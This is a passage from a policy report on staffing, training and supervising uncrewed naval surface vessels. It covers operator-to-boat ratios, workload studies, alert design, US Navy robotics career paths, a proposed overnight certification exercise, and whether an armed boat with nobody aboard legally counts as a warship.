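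Whether two minutes is too long depends on the boat. A boat doing 35 knots covers more than a nautical mile in that time, while a slow surveillance boat in open water barely moves.

The model assumes that each boat gets into trouble independently of the others, but a fog bank, a fishing fleet or a jammer can affect all of them together. If ten boats need help at the same moment and one operator spends a minute on each, the last boat waits nine minutes. In the Navy's May 2025 trial, more than a dozen boats idled at once. If one operator had needed five minutes to restart each boat, restarting 12 would have taken an hour.

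An operator can reduce harm by helping the boat with the least time to spare, rather than the one whose request came first. But the operator has to check every boat to find that one, unless the software estimates how much time each has.

Sharing boats between operators also shortens the wait. In the same model, the average wait is 1.4 minutes when two operators share 20 boats, compared with two minutes when each has ten of their own. But operators who share will often have to help a boat they have not been following.

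### One hundred robots in a mock town

The best-known field evidence for a high ratio comes from land. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that one person can. They studied a November 2021 exercise that DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, ran at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. Small wheeled robots and multi-rotor drones searched a mock town for intelligence, hostile fighters and explosive devices, all represented by printed tags that cameras could easily read.

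One swarm commander at a time directed the robots from a room with no view of them. The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town, and gave orders such as "survey this building". Software chose suitable robots nearby, and each robot planned its own route. The team had written most of the mission beforehand, so the commander could start a whole phase with one command and then add orders as information came in.

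Two people took turns as commander, and Adams and colleagues recorded data on 12 shifts. A chest strap measured heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter measured noise. Every five seconds an algorithm combined these measurements into a workload score out of 100, with 60 or more counted as overload. About every ten minutes the commanders also rated their own workload, stress and fatigue.

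The score reached overload in 377 of 12,181 usable readings (3.1 per cent), or about half an hour in nearly 17 hours, spread over eight of the 12 shifts. The average score was about 47. The worst field shift was on the day distinguished visitors came to watch, when the team set out 91 physical robots and wanted to keep as many as possible moving. In the first 35 minutes of that shift, 16 per cent of the readings were overloads.

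Much of the early work that day was freeing robots that had blocked one another near the launch area. These blockages were a physical example of the problem of simultaneous requests, and the team had expected them. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Adams, 2023) describes how the team adjusted the launch constraints before the exercise to reduce them.

The number of robots was a poor guide to how hard the commander was working. The highest rate of overload, 9 per cent of a shift's readings, came in an hour indoors with only 26 simulated robots, when rain had stopped the outdoor work. The team has no speech recordings from that day, so this figure is less certain than the others. The longest unbroken overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, when the radio network kept failing and the commander was trying to give orders to 30 simulated robots after a restart.

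The commanders' own accounts support this. One felt "red lined" when having to pick robots individually because the software could not be trusted to choose them. This was tedious, and also risky because an order to the wrong robot might have started its propellers near the safety crew. The same commander recalled position reports arriving at least half a minute late: "We were flying blind." A boat's watch team could face both problems when its satellite link is overloaded.

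Most shifts with a single commander had fewer than 100 physical robots, so the figure of "one hundred" often includes simulated robots that the team added. The largest deployment, with 140 physical robots at the start line, had two commanders, who divided the town between them. One said that sharing lowered their workload, but the other said it raised theirs because they had to talk more and work out whose orders had caused what near the boundary.

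The evidence on workload has weaknesses too. Both commanders had helped to develop the system and used it for several hours every week. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload, probably a large part of the job, using an average from a model of a different task. The noise meter failed in every shift. Stress seems to have raised some scores, because it increases heart rate in a person who is standing still. Some of these errors would raise the overload figure and others would lower it, so the true figure could be on either side of 3.1 per cent.

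The commander also had a good deal of help from people who changed batteries, watched for hazards, looked after the dispatch software and passed on messages. The robots cost between about $750 and $3,900 each, so the team could afford to lose some, and several drones crashed on one windy day. A navy could not accept failures as readily in boats that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and share the water with ferries.

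The study is good evidence that an expert with capable software can direct a very large group of cheap robots for up to three and a half hours. Oregon State University's news item, *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, goes further and answers the general question with "Absolutely". The researchers measured how hard the commanders worked, but a person can feel comfortable and still miss a fault. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) reports that another team in the same programme also aimed for one operator to command more than 150 vehicles.

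### What carries over from aircraft

In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) tested six pilots from the drone-delivery company Wing in a simulator. Each pilot worked for one hour with about 30 drones in flight, then another with an average of 76. Workload stayed at about 29 on a similar 100-point scale in both hours and never came near overload. The report says the results "debunk" the theory that having more aircraft harms a pilot's performance.

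That conclusion is too strong, because all six pilots did the busier session second, when they knew what to expect, and practice may have hidden some of the extra work. The pilots also had almost nothing to do for individual drones. The drones took orders, flew and landed by themselves while the pilots watched for other aircraft and bad weather. The pilots' only real decision was whether to pause new departures, because the test excluded the rare command to land immediately. In the fan-out formula, interaction time per drone was close to zero, so the number of drones hardly mattered. Navies can expect similar results with boats only to the extent that the boats handle problems without human help.

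The trial also gives a reason to distrust workload predictions. The researchers had assumed that each extra drone would add less work than the one before, using the formula w = a(1 + 0.5 ln n), where a is the work of watching one drone and n is the number of drones. By this formula, going from 30 to 76 drones should have raised the monitoring work by about 17 per cent. Their full model, which included the other tasks, predicted average workload scores of 78 and 92, well into overload, but the pilots scored about 29. A navy that used such a model to decide how many people to put on watch could get the number badly wrong.

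Changes in the number of vehicles may matter as well as the number itself. Hunt and colleagues showed 34 online volunteers seven-second clips of four to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and the volunteers had to name its colour and rate their workload. Workload ratings tended to stay higher after a small decrease in the number of drones than after no change. Accuracy fell after an increase of eight or more. An operator who suddenly takes over eight boats from a damaged destroyer might therefore do worse at first than one who has supervised them all night. However, the effects were modest, and noticing which drone has vanished is much simpler than supervising a boat.

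Differences between boats and drones affect both terms of the fan-out formula. Many boats are slower, which gives the operator more time. But they have to avoid ferries, nets and yachts on the water, whereas a drone can climb above most obstacles. Wing's pilots could keep drones on the ground, and those already flying would finish their deliveries and land. Fort Campbell's drones had batteries that lasted 10 to 20 minutes, so even a forgotten one would soon come back. A boat can be at sea for weeks, and the operator can't resolve a problem just by stopping it, because it will drift.

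There is little research on boats themselves. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Current Usability Methods Viable for Unmanned Surface Vehicles?*, interviewed nine engineers and users in China and spent 48 hours watching civilian boats do jobs such as detecting algal blooms and inspecting underwater pipes. They argue that the behaviour of vessels, the water around them and the limits of communication require controls designed for boats rather than copied from aircraft. They also found current systems poorly suited to beginners in changing waters, where operators must make timely decisions with incomplete information. Their interviews do not provide a fan-out figure, but they suggest that interaction time for a boat could be long, especially with a new operator.

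The mathematics of queues applies to boats as well as aircraft, and both are hard to direct through a bad link. The figures of 76 and 100 do not apply to boats, because they depend on how long those particular machines could operate unattended and how little it mattered when one failed.

### Long quiet watches

People are poor at watching for rare events, so the long uneventful stretches of a surveillance watch don't necessarily mean the operator can handle more boats. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, and it affects people who have very little to do as well as people who are tired.

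In the Wing trial, researchers changed the text of the weather report near the end of each hour to show conditions in which pilots should pause operations. Two minutes after the change in the first session, four of the six pilots gave a wrong answer about the system's status because they had not noticed the change or had not acted on it. Three were still wrong after more than five minutes. Only one pilot made this kind of mistake in the busier session, probably because the pilots had learned to expect the change. The pilots' workload was comfortably low when they made these mistakes.

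A watch officer cannot tell from a workload score whether an operator knows what is happening. Researchers call that knowledge situation awareness, and usually divide it into noticing something, understanding it and predicting what will follow. An operator might notice that boat six has slowed, understand that weed has fouled its propeller, and predict that the current will carry it into a shipping lane in 40 minutes. Another operator might notice the same low speed but wrongly assume that the boat is giving way to traffic.

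Switching between boats reduces this awareness. An operator who returns to a boat after dealing with six others has to recall what it was doing and find out what has changed. If that takes 30 seconds each time, interaction time in the original example rises from 1 minute to 1.5 minutes, and fan-out falls from ten to seven, before accounting for waiting time.

Close attention to one boat also takes attention away from the rest. Peters, Surana and Bertuccelli (2015), in *Eye-Tracking Metrics for Task-Based Supervisory Control*, recorded where people looked while they ran four or eight simulated vehicles and searched pictures for targets. During searches, one person directed 4 per cent of their gaze at the map showing all the vehicles, and another directed 1 per cent. The searches took up more than 70 per cent of the mission. Two people are far too few to establish a general rate, but the pattern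 is plausible. A watch that expects to study camera pictures should have a second person monitoring the chart.

Alerts are the usual way to keep operators from missing events, but a large fleet can easily produce too many. If each of 30 boats raised one false alarm every two hours, the operator would hear one every four minutes, or 120 in an eight-hour watch. With one real emergency in that watch, fewer than one alarm in 100 would matter, and most people would start dismissing them without checking. Making the alarms less sensitive would reduce false alarms but also miss more real faults.

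Designers can make alerts more useful by changing what they contain. If a satellite fault cuts off 12 boats, the screen should show one alert listing all of them, because separate alerts would hide the common cause and any other problem that arose in the same minute. Alerts should appear in order of the time left before harm. Each should also state what the boat will do if nobody responds, because an operator can safely leave a boat that will turn away from a ferry by itself, but not one that is drifting towards rocks.

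Even when alerts are good, people who trust them tend to stop looking for problems the software has not flagged. Automated advice about targets creates the same problem, and mistakes there can do much more harm. Watch officers can limit the loss of attention by moving people between monitoring and other work every half hour or so, and by practising rare faults in training.

### Directing groups instead of boats

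The Fort Campbell commanders managed so many robots because they rarely steered any of them. Oregon State University quoted Adams comparing the commander to an American football quarterback, who picks a play and makes small adjustments. The commander could pick particular robots, pick a group or let the software choose. Someone commanding boats might similarly order four of them to stay spread across a channel until dawn. The software would decide where each boat goes and send a replacement when one runs low on fuel.

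An operator can direct each boat's movements, which is control by vehicle, or assign tasks to groups of boats, which is control by task. Peters and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment by Cummings and others, run on the same simulator that Peters's team used, in which control by task performed better in many respects. This is probably because an operator with 20 boats in five groups has five tasks to plan and check instead of 20 routes, and sending more boats to an existing task adds little planning.

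The operator still has to deal with faults one boat at a time. If each of the 20 boats developed a fault every three hours and each fault took five minutes to sort out, faults alone would take up 33 minutes of every hour. Better grouping would not reduce that figure, although more reliable engines would. The fan-out of a well-designed system may therefore depend more on how often its boats break down than on the console.

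Operators also need a quick way to switch from viewing the group to viewing a single boat. Hunt and colleagues point out that summary displays such as heat maps can reduce workload, but operators often still want to see individual robots to diagnose faults. A display that showed a group of five boats as healthy because four were working would hide the fault in the fifth.

The Fort Campbell team had concluded from earlier exercises that live video added little outdoors, because the pictures were poor, bandwidth was limited and vehicles often lost their connection. Boats have the same bandwidth problem, so a console should probably show still images of selected contacts and open a video feed only on request.

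The safest arrangement for routine work is for the operator to assign tasks to the boats and keep direct control of a single boat for emergencies. An operator who takes direct control should hand their other boats to a colleague, because steering one boat through traffic requires continuous attention. Their fan-out, the number of boats they can handle at once, is then one.

### Claims of one operator, many boats

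In the demonstration that MarineLink described as a milestone, one operator, in or on the loop, directed three boats made by the American firm MARTAC to swarm a target. By the fan-out formula, one person can supervise three boats if the neglect time is twice the interaction time. If each intervention took a minute, each boat would need to run unattended for only two minutes. The boats also shared one target and one task, which is the easiest case for a single operator. The demonstration is therefore weak support for a ratio of one to ten.

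Larger numbers usually describe how many vehicles the software can coordinate. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) report in *GURU* that their company's system coordinates simulated teams of 200 aircraft, while a person approves consequential actions and can override the system. A computer can divide work among 200 machines, and adding more may be fairly easy, but each added machine can also bring more actions for the person to approve. If each aircraft needed one approval an hour, a request would arrive every 18 seconds, leaving the person little time to consider it.

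A convincing test of whether one person can supervise ten boats would last several weeks and use ordinary watchstanders, not the people who designed the console. The testers would count everyone who helped, including technicians and company staff. They would stop two or three boats at once, slow the link and feed one boat a false position, all without warning the operators. They would then report how long each boat waited for help and how many problems went unnoticed. Asking the operators how busy they felt would not be enough. At Fort Campbell, commanders rated their own workload at 33 on average, while the sensor estimate was about 47, although the two scales may not match exactly.

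Until someone runs such a test, navies should set the size of a watch by its busiest hour, not its average one. One person might supervise ten boats in open ocean, with two more operators ready to take over some of the boats before they enter a crowded strait. Those two could do maintenance planning or other work while they wait, but they would have to be awake and close to a console. The figure of 120 operators a day for 400 boats would then be a minimum.

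## What must operators and commanders be trained to do?

In July 2026 the US Navy had 461 sailors in the trade that will supply most of the operators for its uncrewed boats, and which also staffs drone aircraft, underwater craft and ground robots. The Navy has created jobs and qualifications quickly, but it has said much less publicly about what a person must be able to do before taking charge of ten boats at night.

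### A trade with few beginners

The Navy created the Robotics Warfare Specialist rating, an enlisted trade, in February 2024. Correll (2024), in *Navy introduces new robotics warfare rating*, quoted the announcement that the trade would at first be "small and highly selective". It took in serving sailors, most of whom had already worked with uncrewed craft, so it started with very few junior sailors.

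The U.S. Navy's staffing sheet *Robotics Warfare Specialist* (2026) shows that this imbalance remains. On 17 July 2026 the rating had 102 per cent of its authorised strength, up from 77 per cent in December (U.S. Navy, 2025). But it had only 16 petty officers third class, the most junior grade to pilot craft, for 48 posts, while two grades higher it had 143 people for 120 posts. The junior gap should close by itself, because another 54 sailors are still below petty officer and promotion usually takes about two years. A shortage ashore, where the instructors work, may last longer. Only 120 sailors filled the 166 posts there, while posts at sea were 112 per cent filled.

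Recruits need about nine months of training to become robotics warfare specialists, according to the U.S. Navy's *NEOCS Package for the Establishment of the Robotics Warfare Specialist Rating*. That covers ten weeks of basic training, a trade school whose length the Navy had not yet decided, and a course on one kind of craft. The Navy told applicants that it planned to send the first recruits to its school for electronics technicians and to open a dedicated robotics school by fiscal 2026. For the four-year first tour at sea, the original career plan lists helicopter squadrons, drone-aircraft squadrons and bomb-disposal units, but not USV squadrons.

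Sailors from other trades also direct the boats. During the BALTOPS exercise in June 2026, DVIDS photographed an information systems technician in the Gdynia operations centre plotting a boat's path. A boatswain's mate, whose trade is traditional deck seamanship, steered another boat around the harbour with a short-range controller, according to DVIDS's *USVDIV-32 prepares for swarm with USS Mount Whitney (LCC/JCC 20)* (2026).

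The Navy has not finished designing a qualification for these operators, so it is using an existing one. Lieutenant Miles Graham, who commanded a detachment of medium USVs, told a conference that his sailors were earning the Craftmaster insignia, which the Navy gives to enlisted people who captain tugs and landing craft. Military Times reported that they qualify because sailors still board medium USVs to steer them in and out of port, which takes the same skills as handling a tug. Officials expect later vessels to enter port by themselves, and their operators would probably no longer qualify.

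### Officers who alternate between ships and boats

In March 2026, Ensigns Patrick Close and Andrew Xie became the first officers to finish a twelve-month tour at Unmanned Surface Vessel Squadron One under the new Surface Warfare Officer – Unmanned career path. During the tour they planned missions, led sailors and worked with manufacturers, and they formally qualified as unmanned surface system specialists. Officers on this path then alternate between warships and USV units, according to DVIDS's *First SWO U Officers set to bring unmanned expertise to the Fleet*. The Navy has also begun reserving places for newcomers, and DVIDS's *Midshipmen Earn Elite 'Blue Chip' Assignments* reported that Squadron One offered posts to two midshipmen after a summer cruise.

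Close and Xie spent their year with the uncrewed boats before taking the basic course for junior officers and joining a warship. They could learn the new work without habits from crewed ships, but they also helped run uncrewed vessels before they had qualified to handle a crewed one. When Captain Hank Adams set up his operations centre in 2020, he wanted junior officers who already knew ship-handling. Learning ship-handling first seems better for anyone who has to judge whether a boat's turn is sensible.

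Lieutenants can command a USV division for a single 18-month tour at Port Hueneme, San Diego or Bahrain, according to *Surface Warfare Officer Community Brief* (Angelinas, 2026). Captain Ed Angelinas heads the office that assigns surface officers to jobs, and his career chart lists squadron command and posts in Task Force 59 as later steps. Lieutenant Cyrus Eradi took over Division 12 in May 2026 after serving as fire control officer of a destroyer, DVIDS (2026) reported. Division commanders also have to develop new tactics for using the vessels with crewed ships, and 18 months is a short time to learn the boats, write those tactics and test them.

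The Navy requires junior officers to log 100 hours as officer of the deck, the person in charge of a ship's movements, before their next tour. Angelinas gives no equivalent minimum for hours spent supervising USVs. He lists 16-week courses for tactics instructors in air and missile defence, mine warfare, amphibious warfare, and combat against ships and submarines, but none in robotics. The new development centre may fill this gap, since Ceder says its first job is to teach sailors to understand the systems well enough to use them in combat.

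### Skills on watch

The fullest public description of the enlisted job is the U.S. Navy's *Robotics Warfare Specialist (RW)* (2026), an official list of tasks by pay grade. Petty officers third class pilot craft, update their missions, hand them over on station and repair nearly everything on them. Petty officers second class develop mission plans and evaluate crews, and chief petty officers approve plans. The list includes no tasks on the collision rules, lost links or rules of engagement. The Navy may teach these subjects in courses on particular boats, but they belong in the common standard because an operator who is weak in any of them is dangerous.

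Seamanship is harder to exercise from a distance. An officer on a bridge feels the hull slam and hears the engine labour, whereas a remote operator must infer both from video and instrument readings. The operator also can't see as far, because a camera two metres above the water has a horizon about three nautical miles away, compared with more than eight from a bridge 16 metres up. Time aboard a similar crewed boat in bad weather would teach operators what the readings mean. They also need to know the collision rules as well as any bridge officer does, because the software may apply them wrongly.

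Operators easily notice a boat that has stopped, but they can miss one that is reporting a false position or is in the wrong mode, like the towed boat whose autonomy a man on the dock had accidentally unlocked. It is useful for operators to predict what a boat's instruments should show before looking at them. If boat six should be in 40 metres of water and its depth sounder reads 15, something is wrong, even if its symbol looks normal on the chart.

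An operator may not have time to take over safely. A boat doing 30 knots and a ferry doing 20 on a head-on course close a nautical mile in 72 seconds. If the operator needs 30 seconds to understand the situation, 42 remain to choose a turn, send the order and see the boat respond. The software may already have begun a turn to starboard, and a late order to port would make matters worse. Training therefore has to include cases where the operator should leave the boat alone.

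An operator who loses contact with a boat should mark its last position, work out where its settings will take it, warn anyone nearby and prepare one order for when the link returns. The operator may be tempted to keep sending orders, but some of these could arrive late and pull the boat out of its lost-link behaviour.

An operator's main job in applying the rules of engagement is to describe accurately what they see. An operator who reports "two fighters with a launcher" instead of "two people and a long object" has partly made the decision for the officer who has the authority to make it. The operator must also know which permissions are in force, who gave them and when they expire.

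### What the others need to know

A mission commander runs the watch and decides how to divide its attention. Under the Navy's enlisted career plan, sailors qualify for this role in their third sea tour, after about 17 years. A division's lieutenant will usually have served far less. Quinn and colleagues, the trainee officers at Gdynia, noted that a junior officer works among "highly experienced and specialized enlisted personnel". Such an officer has to learn when to rely on the chief's judgement and when to overrule it.

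Mission commanders also have to know the conditions in which the boat has been tested. If it has avoided traffic only in daylight and in waves of up to 1.5 metres, sending it through a fishing fleet on a foggy night is an experiment. That may still be worth doing in a war, but the commander should understand this and tell whoever is accountable for the result. A one-page summary of what was tested, what failed and what remains untested would help more than the manufacturer's brochure.

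Maintainers decide whether a boat is fit to leave. They need to understand software as well as pumps, because a configuration mistake reportedly caused the failure of the Navy's 30-boat trial in May 2025. The Navy's task list makes petty officers second class responsible for tracking software versions and patches. A maintainer should be able to refuse a boat with the wrong software version as readily as one with a leaking fuel line, and officers need to accept the refusal.

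Most of a strike group's staff will never use the console, but they need to know what to ask for and how quickly requests can overload the watch. If three staff officers each send one small change to the same operator within five minutes, they may cause the overload that the watch was sized to avoid. Staff should practise sending requests through the mission commander and working without a video feed when the link is full.

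Legal advisers have to give some of their advice earlier for an uncrewed boat than for a crewed ship. A lawyer aboard a destroyer can advise the captain while both look at the same contact. An uncrewed boat may lose its link, so some of that advice has to go into the plan before departure. The lawyer must therefore understand what the boat's sensors can distinguish and what it will do on its own. Training alongside operators would teach lawyers how little a camera picture sometimes shows.

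### What a simulator can teach

USV operators work at a screen whether the vessel is real or simulated, so they can train on the real console, while a ship simulator has to imitate a bridge. Instructors can simulate a lost link or a fouled propeller, or give one trainee ten boats at once, and repeat the exercise until the trainee handles it well.

The US Naval Academy's summer training in 2026 combined simulation with time at sea. Midshipmen first ran simulated missions, using search patterns written in code, to map the seabed, track targets and practise dealing with threats. They then went to sea in 100-foot patrol craft, from which academy crews launched robotic systems for the first time, according to the War Department. The academy kept navigation and damage control in the same summer block, so midshipmen learned to use robotic systems alongside a sailor's ordinary work. It plans to teach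 robotic systems across all four years of its course.

A simulator contains only the faults its designers thought of. It would not have prepared operators for a towed boat trying to stay 80 metres from the vessel towing it, unless a designer had already seen that problem. Logs from real failures are therefore valuable training material. The Navy could use them to have every watch team work through the rejected commands of May 2025 and the Starlink outage that August, with the same information the original operators had.

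Simulated faults also come too often. A trainee who meets six in a two-hour session learns to expect one every 20 minutes, but an operator on real watches may go a week without any. The Wing pilots probably learned to expect the changed weather report in the same way. Some sessions should therefore contain no faults, and the trainee should not know which sessions those are.

Trainees have to learn other parts of the job on a real boat, such as lifting it by crane in a crosswind, clearing weed from an intake and coping when a spare part is in another country. They also need to feel some responsibility for a vessel that could hurt someone, because people tend to take risks with simulated boats that they would not take with real ones.

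### How manual skills fade

People lose some skills much faster than others when automation takes over. In a 2014 study, the NASA psychologist Stephen Casner and his colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots could still scan their instruments and fly by hand fairly well, even those who said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on these tasks.

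This suggests that a USV operator may remember how to steer long after losing the habit of working out where the boat is. The study was small and did not follow the same pilots over several years, so it provides little evidence of how quickly the loss happens. But it indicates that an hour of plotting a boat's position with the chart display switched off would be more useful than an hour of driving round a harbour, which would mostly exercise the ability that lasts.

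Evidence on how AI affects people's skill at searching pictures comes from medicine. In 2025, researchers in Poland reported on doctors who had begun using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, the doctors found growths in about 28 per cent of patients before its introduction and about 22 per cent afterwards. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so differences between the two groups might explain part of the fall. But if the effect is real, watchkeepers who rely on software to pick out small craft in camera pictures may become worse at spotting them unaided.

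To address this kind of problem among navigators, the Navy lengthened their course from five weeks in 2025 to seven. The course begins with manual methods, including taking the sun's height with a sextant, before introducing the electronic chart. An instructor told DVIDS's *Steering the Fleet* that graduates can look at the display and say, "that doesn't look right." The pass rate for enlisted navigation specialists rose by 17 per cent, but the extra two weeks alone could explain that, and passing a course does not prove that the skill lasts. Teaching manual methods first is still a good principle for USV operators, because someone who can work out a position by hand has an independent way to check the position on the display.

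Crews of medium USVs currently get some manual practice whenever they bring a vessel into port, which is why they can earn the Craftmaster badge. Once the vessels dock themselves, crews will lose that practice unless the Navy schedules it. Robotics specialists who moved over from other trades may have skills that could fade, but newer ones who went straight from electronics school to a console may never have learned those skills.

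The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence act for fiscal 2027 would make the Pentagon assess how AI use affects "the maintenance and retention of essential warfighter skills", the Arms Control Association reported. The provision comes from a bipartisan bill by Senators Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton. Without waiting for Congress, the Navy could test operators without automation at the end of their course and again after six months and a year, comparing those who practised monthly with those who did not. It should start while many people who learned the older methods are still in the trade, because later there will be no one to compare the newcomers with.

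### Specialists or everyone?

In October 2026 the US Army introduced its first ten robotics technicians, specialist warrant officers who will advise commanders on using autonomous systems and will program, build and repair them. In their 19-week course, they must build drones that navigate without GPS or radio, according to Military Times' *US Army creates robotics technician job to focus on drone warfare* (2026). Jerry Brown, the senior warrant officer of the Army's special forces command, said the work "cannot be an additional task or an additional hat" for members of a special forces team, who already have too much to master.

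A US naval officer may run a ship's engineering department in one job and join a different type of ship in the next. Dinglasan, a serving officer, argues in *SWO Specialization* that this produces destroyer captains who may know little about their ship's main combat system. He wants surface officers to specialise by type of ship, and cites a 2021 GAO survey in which 67 per cent of them favoured some form of specialisation. Those preferences are not evidence that specialists fight better, but his complaint about spreading people too thinly applies at least as strongly to robotics.

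Angelinas expects competency in uncrewed systems to become standard for surface officers. This would be useful because a destroyer captain may receive control of two boats for a night. If only the specialists understand the boats, the captain cannot question their advice or take over sensibly if the specialists are injured.

The Royal Navy's mine clearance force mainly gives its uncrewed boats to mine warfare specialists, while the US robotics trade trains robotics specialists who may join almost any kind of unit. The British method gives operators better judgement about what they are looking at, but it is harder to copy for a medium USV because no single older trade covers all the jobs such a vessel may do.

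The US Navy should train its operators and division commanders in depth and give every other surface officer a short compulsory course. A week would probably be enough for an officer to practice accepting a boat from another station, reading its tested limits, ordering an emergency stop and standing one watch during which the link fails. Alternating tours will keep the specialists in touch with the rest of the fleet, but the software will have changed by the time an officer returns from two years on a destroyer. USV officers should requalify after time away, as pilots do before flying an aircraft again.

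### Learning from the manufacturer

Manufacturers' staff now do much of the teaching. According to the U.S. Navy account, Anduril's representatives ran the simulations that prepared trainees for the watch in Gdynia. Companies also taught part of the academy's summer course. Their staff know the newest software better than uniformed personnel do, and the Navy has few instructors to replace them, with more than a quarter of the robotics trade's shore posts empty.

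A company's instructor can explain how the product should work, but has less reason to dwell on how it fails. Even a candid instructor makes the Navy dependent on the company, and the knowledge may leave with the staff if the Navy ends the contract. A watch team that has always had an engineer in the room may not realize how much it relies on that engineer until the engineer is unavailable. The law may also limit what civilians can do at the controls of an armed boat.

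In Poland, members of Task Force 66 unpacked a new Kraken boat, set it up and learned to use it from the manuals, then taught others. Learning this way is slow, and a poor manual could lead everyone to make the same mistake. It would be better for the company to teach the Navy's first instructors, who would then teach and examine everyone else. The instructors should base their tests on independent trial results, including the failures.

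### An exercise for a watch team

A good final test would run overnight for eight hours and put a mission commander and two operators in charge of two real boats and eight simulated ones. A maintainer, a legal adviser and an officer playing the strike group's staff would take part by phone or message. Company staff would stay out of the building. A crewed safety boat would follow the real boats and have its own means of stopping them.

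The team would not know whether or when faults would occur. After three hours in which nothing went wrong, the examiners would introduce the following events, some of which would overlap. The thresholds are starting points, which the Navy should adjust after seeing how experienced teams perform.

| Event | To pass, the team must |
|---|---|
| False signals shift one simulated boat's reported position at three knots | Notice within ten minutes, before the error exceeds half a nautical mile, and stop relying on the satellite position |
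| A satellite fault cuts off four simulated boats for 25 minutes | Recognise a single cause, plot where each boat should be within five minutes, and be right to within half a mile when contact returns |
| A simulated boat acknowledges a stop order but continues at 20 knots | Notice from another boat's radar within one minute, use the separate emergency stop and warn nearby vessels |
| The strike group's staff ask for a simulated weapon to be fired, ten minutes after permission has expired | Withhold fire, report the expiry and ask the proper authority for a decision |
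| A second station asks to take over two simulated boats during the satellite fault | Delay the transfer or complete it correctly, with one controller for each boat throughout |
| The examiners switch off automatic steering on one real boat | Steer it by camera for ten minutes, never coming within 300 metres of the safety boat |

The team would fail immediately if it fired without valid permission, left a boat with two controllers, or made an approach that forced the safety boat to intervene. It could miss one of the other thresholds and repeat that event on another night, but it would have to meet all the rest.

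Examiners would also fail a team that intervened unnecessarily more than twice in the eight hours. Otherwise a team could pass by stopping every boat at the first odd reading, a habit that would make the team useless on a real patrol. At the end, the mission commander would have 30 minutes to reconstruct the night's events from the watch log, without help from the software. An examiner would compare that account with the boats' records, and the team would pass only if the two agreed on who controlled each boat, and under what permission, at every moment of the watch.

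## Is an armed boat with nobody aboard legally a warship, and which navigation rules bind it?

A watch team needs to know its boat's legal status. Foreign police are not allowed to board a warship, and in wartime a warship may attack the enemy and stop neutral merchant ships. If an armed boat with nobody aboard is not a warship, its operators may lack some of these rights. Lawyers disagree about whether it is one, mainly because they read one phrase of a treaty differently.

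### The four parts of Article 29

Article 29 of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship as a ship that belongs to a state's armed forces, carries outward marks of its nationality, is under the command of a commissioned officer on the official service list, and has a crew under military discipline. The United States never joined the Convention. Since 1983, however, it has treated everything in it except the rules on seabed mining and compulsory settlement of disputes as customary law, which binds states because they generally follow it and accept it as binding. Cynthia Parmley and Raul Pedrozo of the US Naval War College explain this in the Lieber Institute's *New Edition of The Commander’s Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* (2022).

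An uncrewed boat can fairly easily count as a ship. The Convention does not define the word, but other treaties define it broadly. The main treaty on pollution from ships covers "a vessel of any type whatsoever", and the collision regulations cover any watercraft that can serve as transport on water. Neither definition mentions people aboard. Fletcher, Lesse and colleagues (2025), in *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems*, report that Britain registered 23 uncrewed craft as vessels in 2021 alone, and that a Canadian court ruled in 2002 that an uncrewed submersible was a vessel.

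The meaning of "belonging to the armed forces" is less clear. According to *From technology to law*, Article 29 leaves open whether the state must own the boat, control it or only be responsible for it. A boat that a company owns and runs under a navy contract might therefore fail this requirement, whether or not it has a crew.

Marks of nationality are simple to add. A surface boat can fly a naval ensign, and Imura, in *Unmanned Maritime Systems and Warships*, suggests painting a flag on underwater craft. The marks let a neutral captain see whose vessel is giving him orders, but on a boat two metres high he may not be able to read them until it is very close.

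The US Navy can also name a commissioned officer for each boat, since a lieutenant commands every USV division. That officer can command from ashore, but software cannot fill the post because only people can belong to armed forces.

Imura, a legal adviser in Japan's navy, adds that commanders must know what their vessels are doing. He accepts a boat as a warship if a human is in or on the loop, but not if humans are out of the loop. The *Newport Manual* disagrees. James Kraska, who co-wrote it, writes in the Lieber Institute's *A Map to the Second Edition of the Newport Manual* (2025) that a vessel operating independently of human decisions may still have its officer and crew ashore or on another ship.

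Imura's test is hard to apply to a boat that loses its satellite link for an hour. If the boat's status depended on the link, it would stop being a warship when someone jammed the link and become one again when the jamming ended. He is probably thinking of boats designed to operate without any human involvement after launch. An officer who set the patrol's limits and approved the lost-link plan still has a reasonable claim to be in command during the outage.

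The remaining part of the definition requires the ship to be "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline". The sailors who ran the boats from Gdynia were under naval discipline but were not aboard.

### Must the crew be aboard?

The requirement comes from the effort to end privateering. Until the mid-19th century, governments licensed private shipowners to attack enemy trade, and some owners abused their licences. The Paris Declaration of 1856 abolished the practice. In 1907 a Hague convention set conditions for turning merchant ships into warships, including command by an officer and military discipline, so that governments could not bring privateers back under another name. Later treaties, including the 1982 Convention, adopted much the same conditions.

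The United States holds that a warship's crew can be anywhere. The *Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* (2022), issued jointly by the U.S. Navy, Marine Corps and Coast Guard, states that warships "may be remotely commanded, crewed, and operated". *The Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare* agrees. Its authors, who came from six countries, explained in Defense One (2023) that the older San Remo Manual was written in the 1990s without uncrewed warships in mind.

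The case for this reading rests on the purpose of the rule. In *The Warship's Remote Operator*, Cheema and Sarandinaki (2024), US Navy lawyers giving their own views, argue that the drafters wanted state oversight and military discipline, not the physical presence of sailors. They add that calling such boats warships also helps other countries because it confirms that a state is responsible for what the boats do. Imura points out that even the main safety treaty for merchant ships sets no minimum crew size, and that some scholars therefore think a crew of zero could be adequate.

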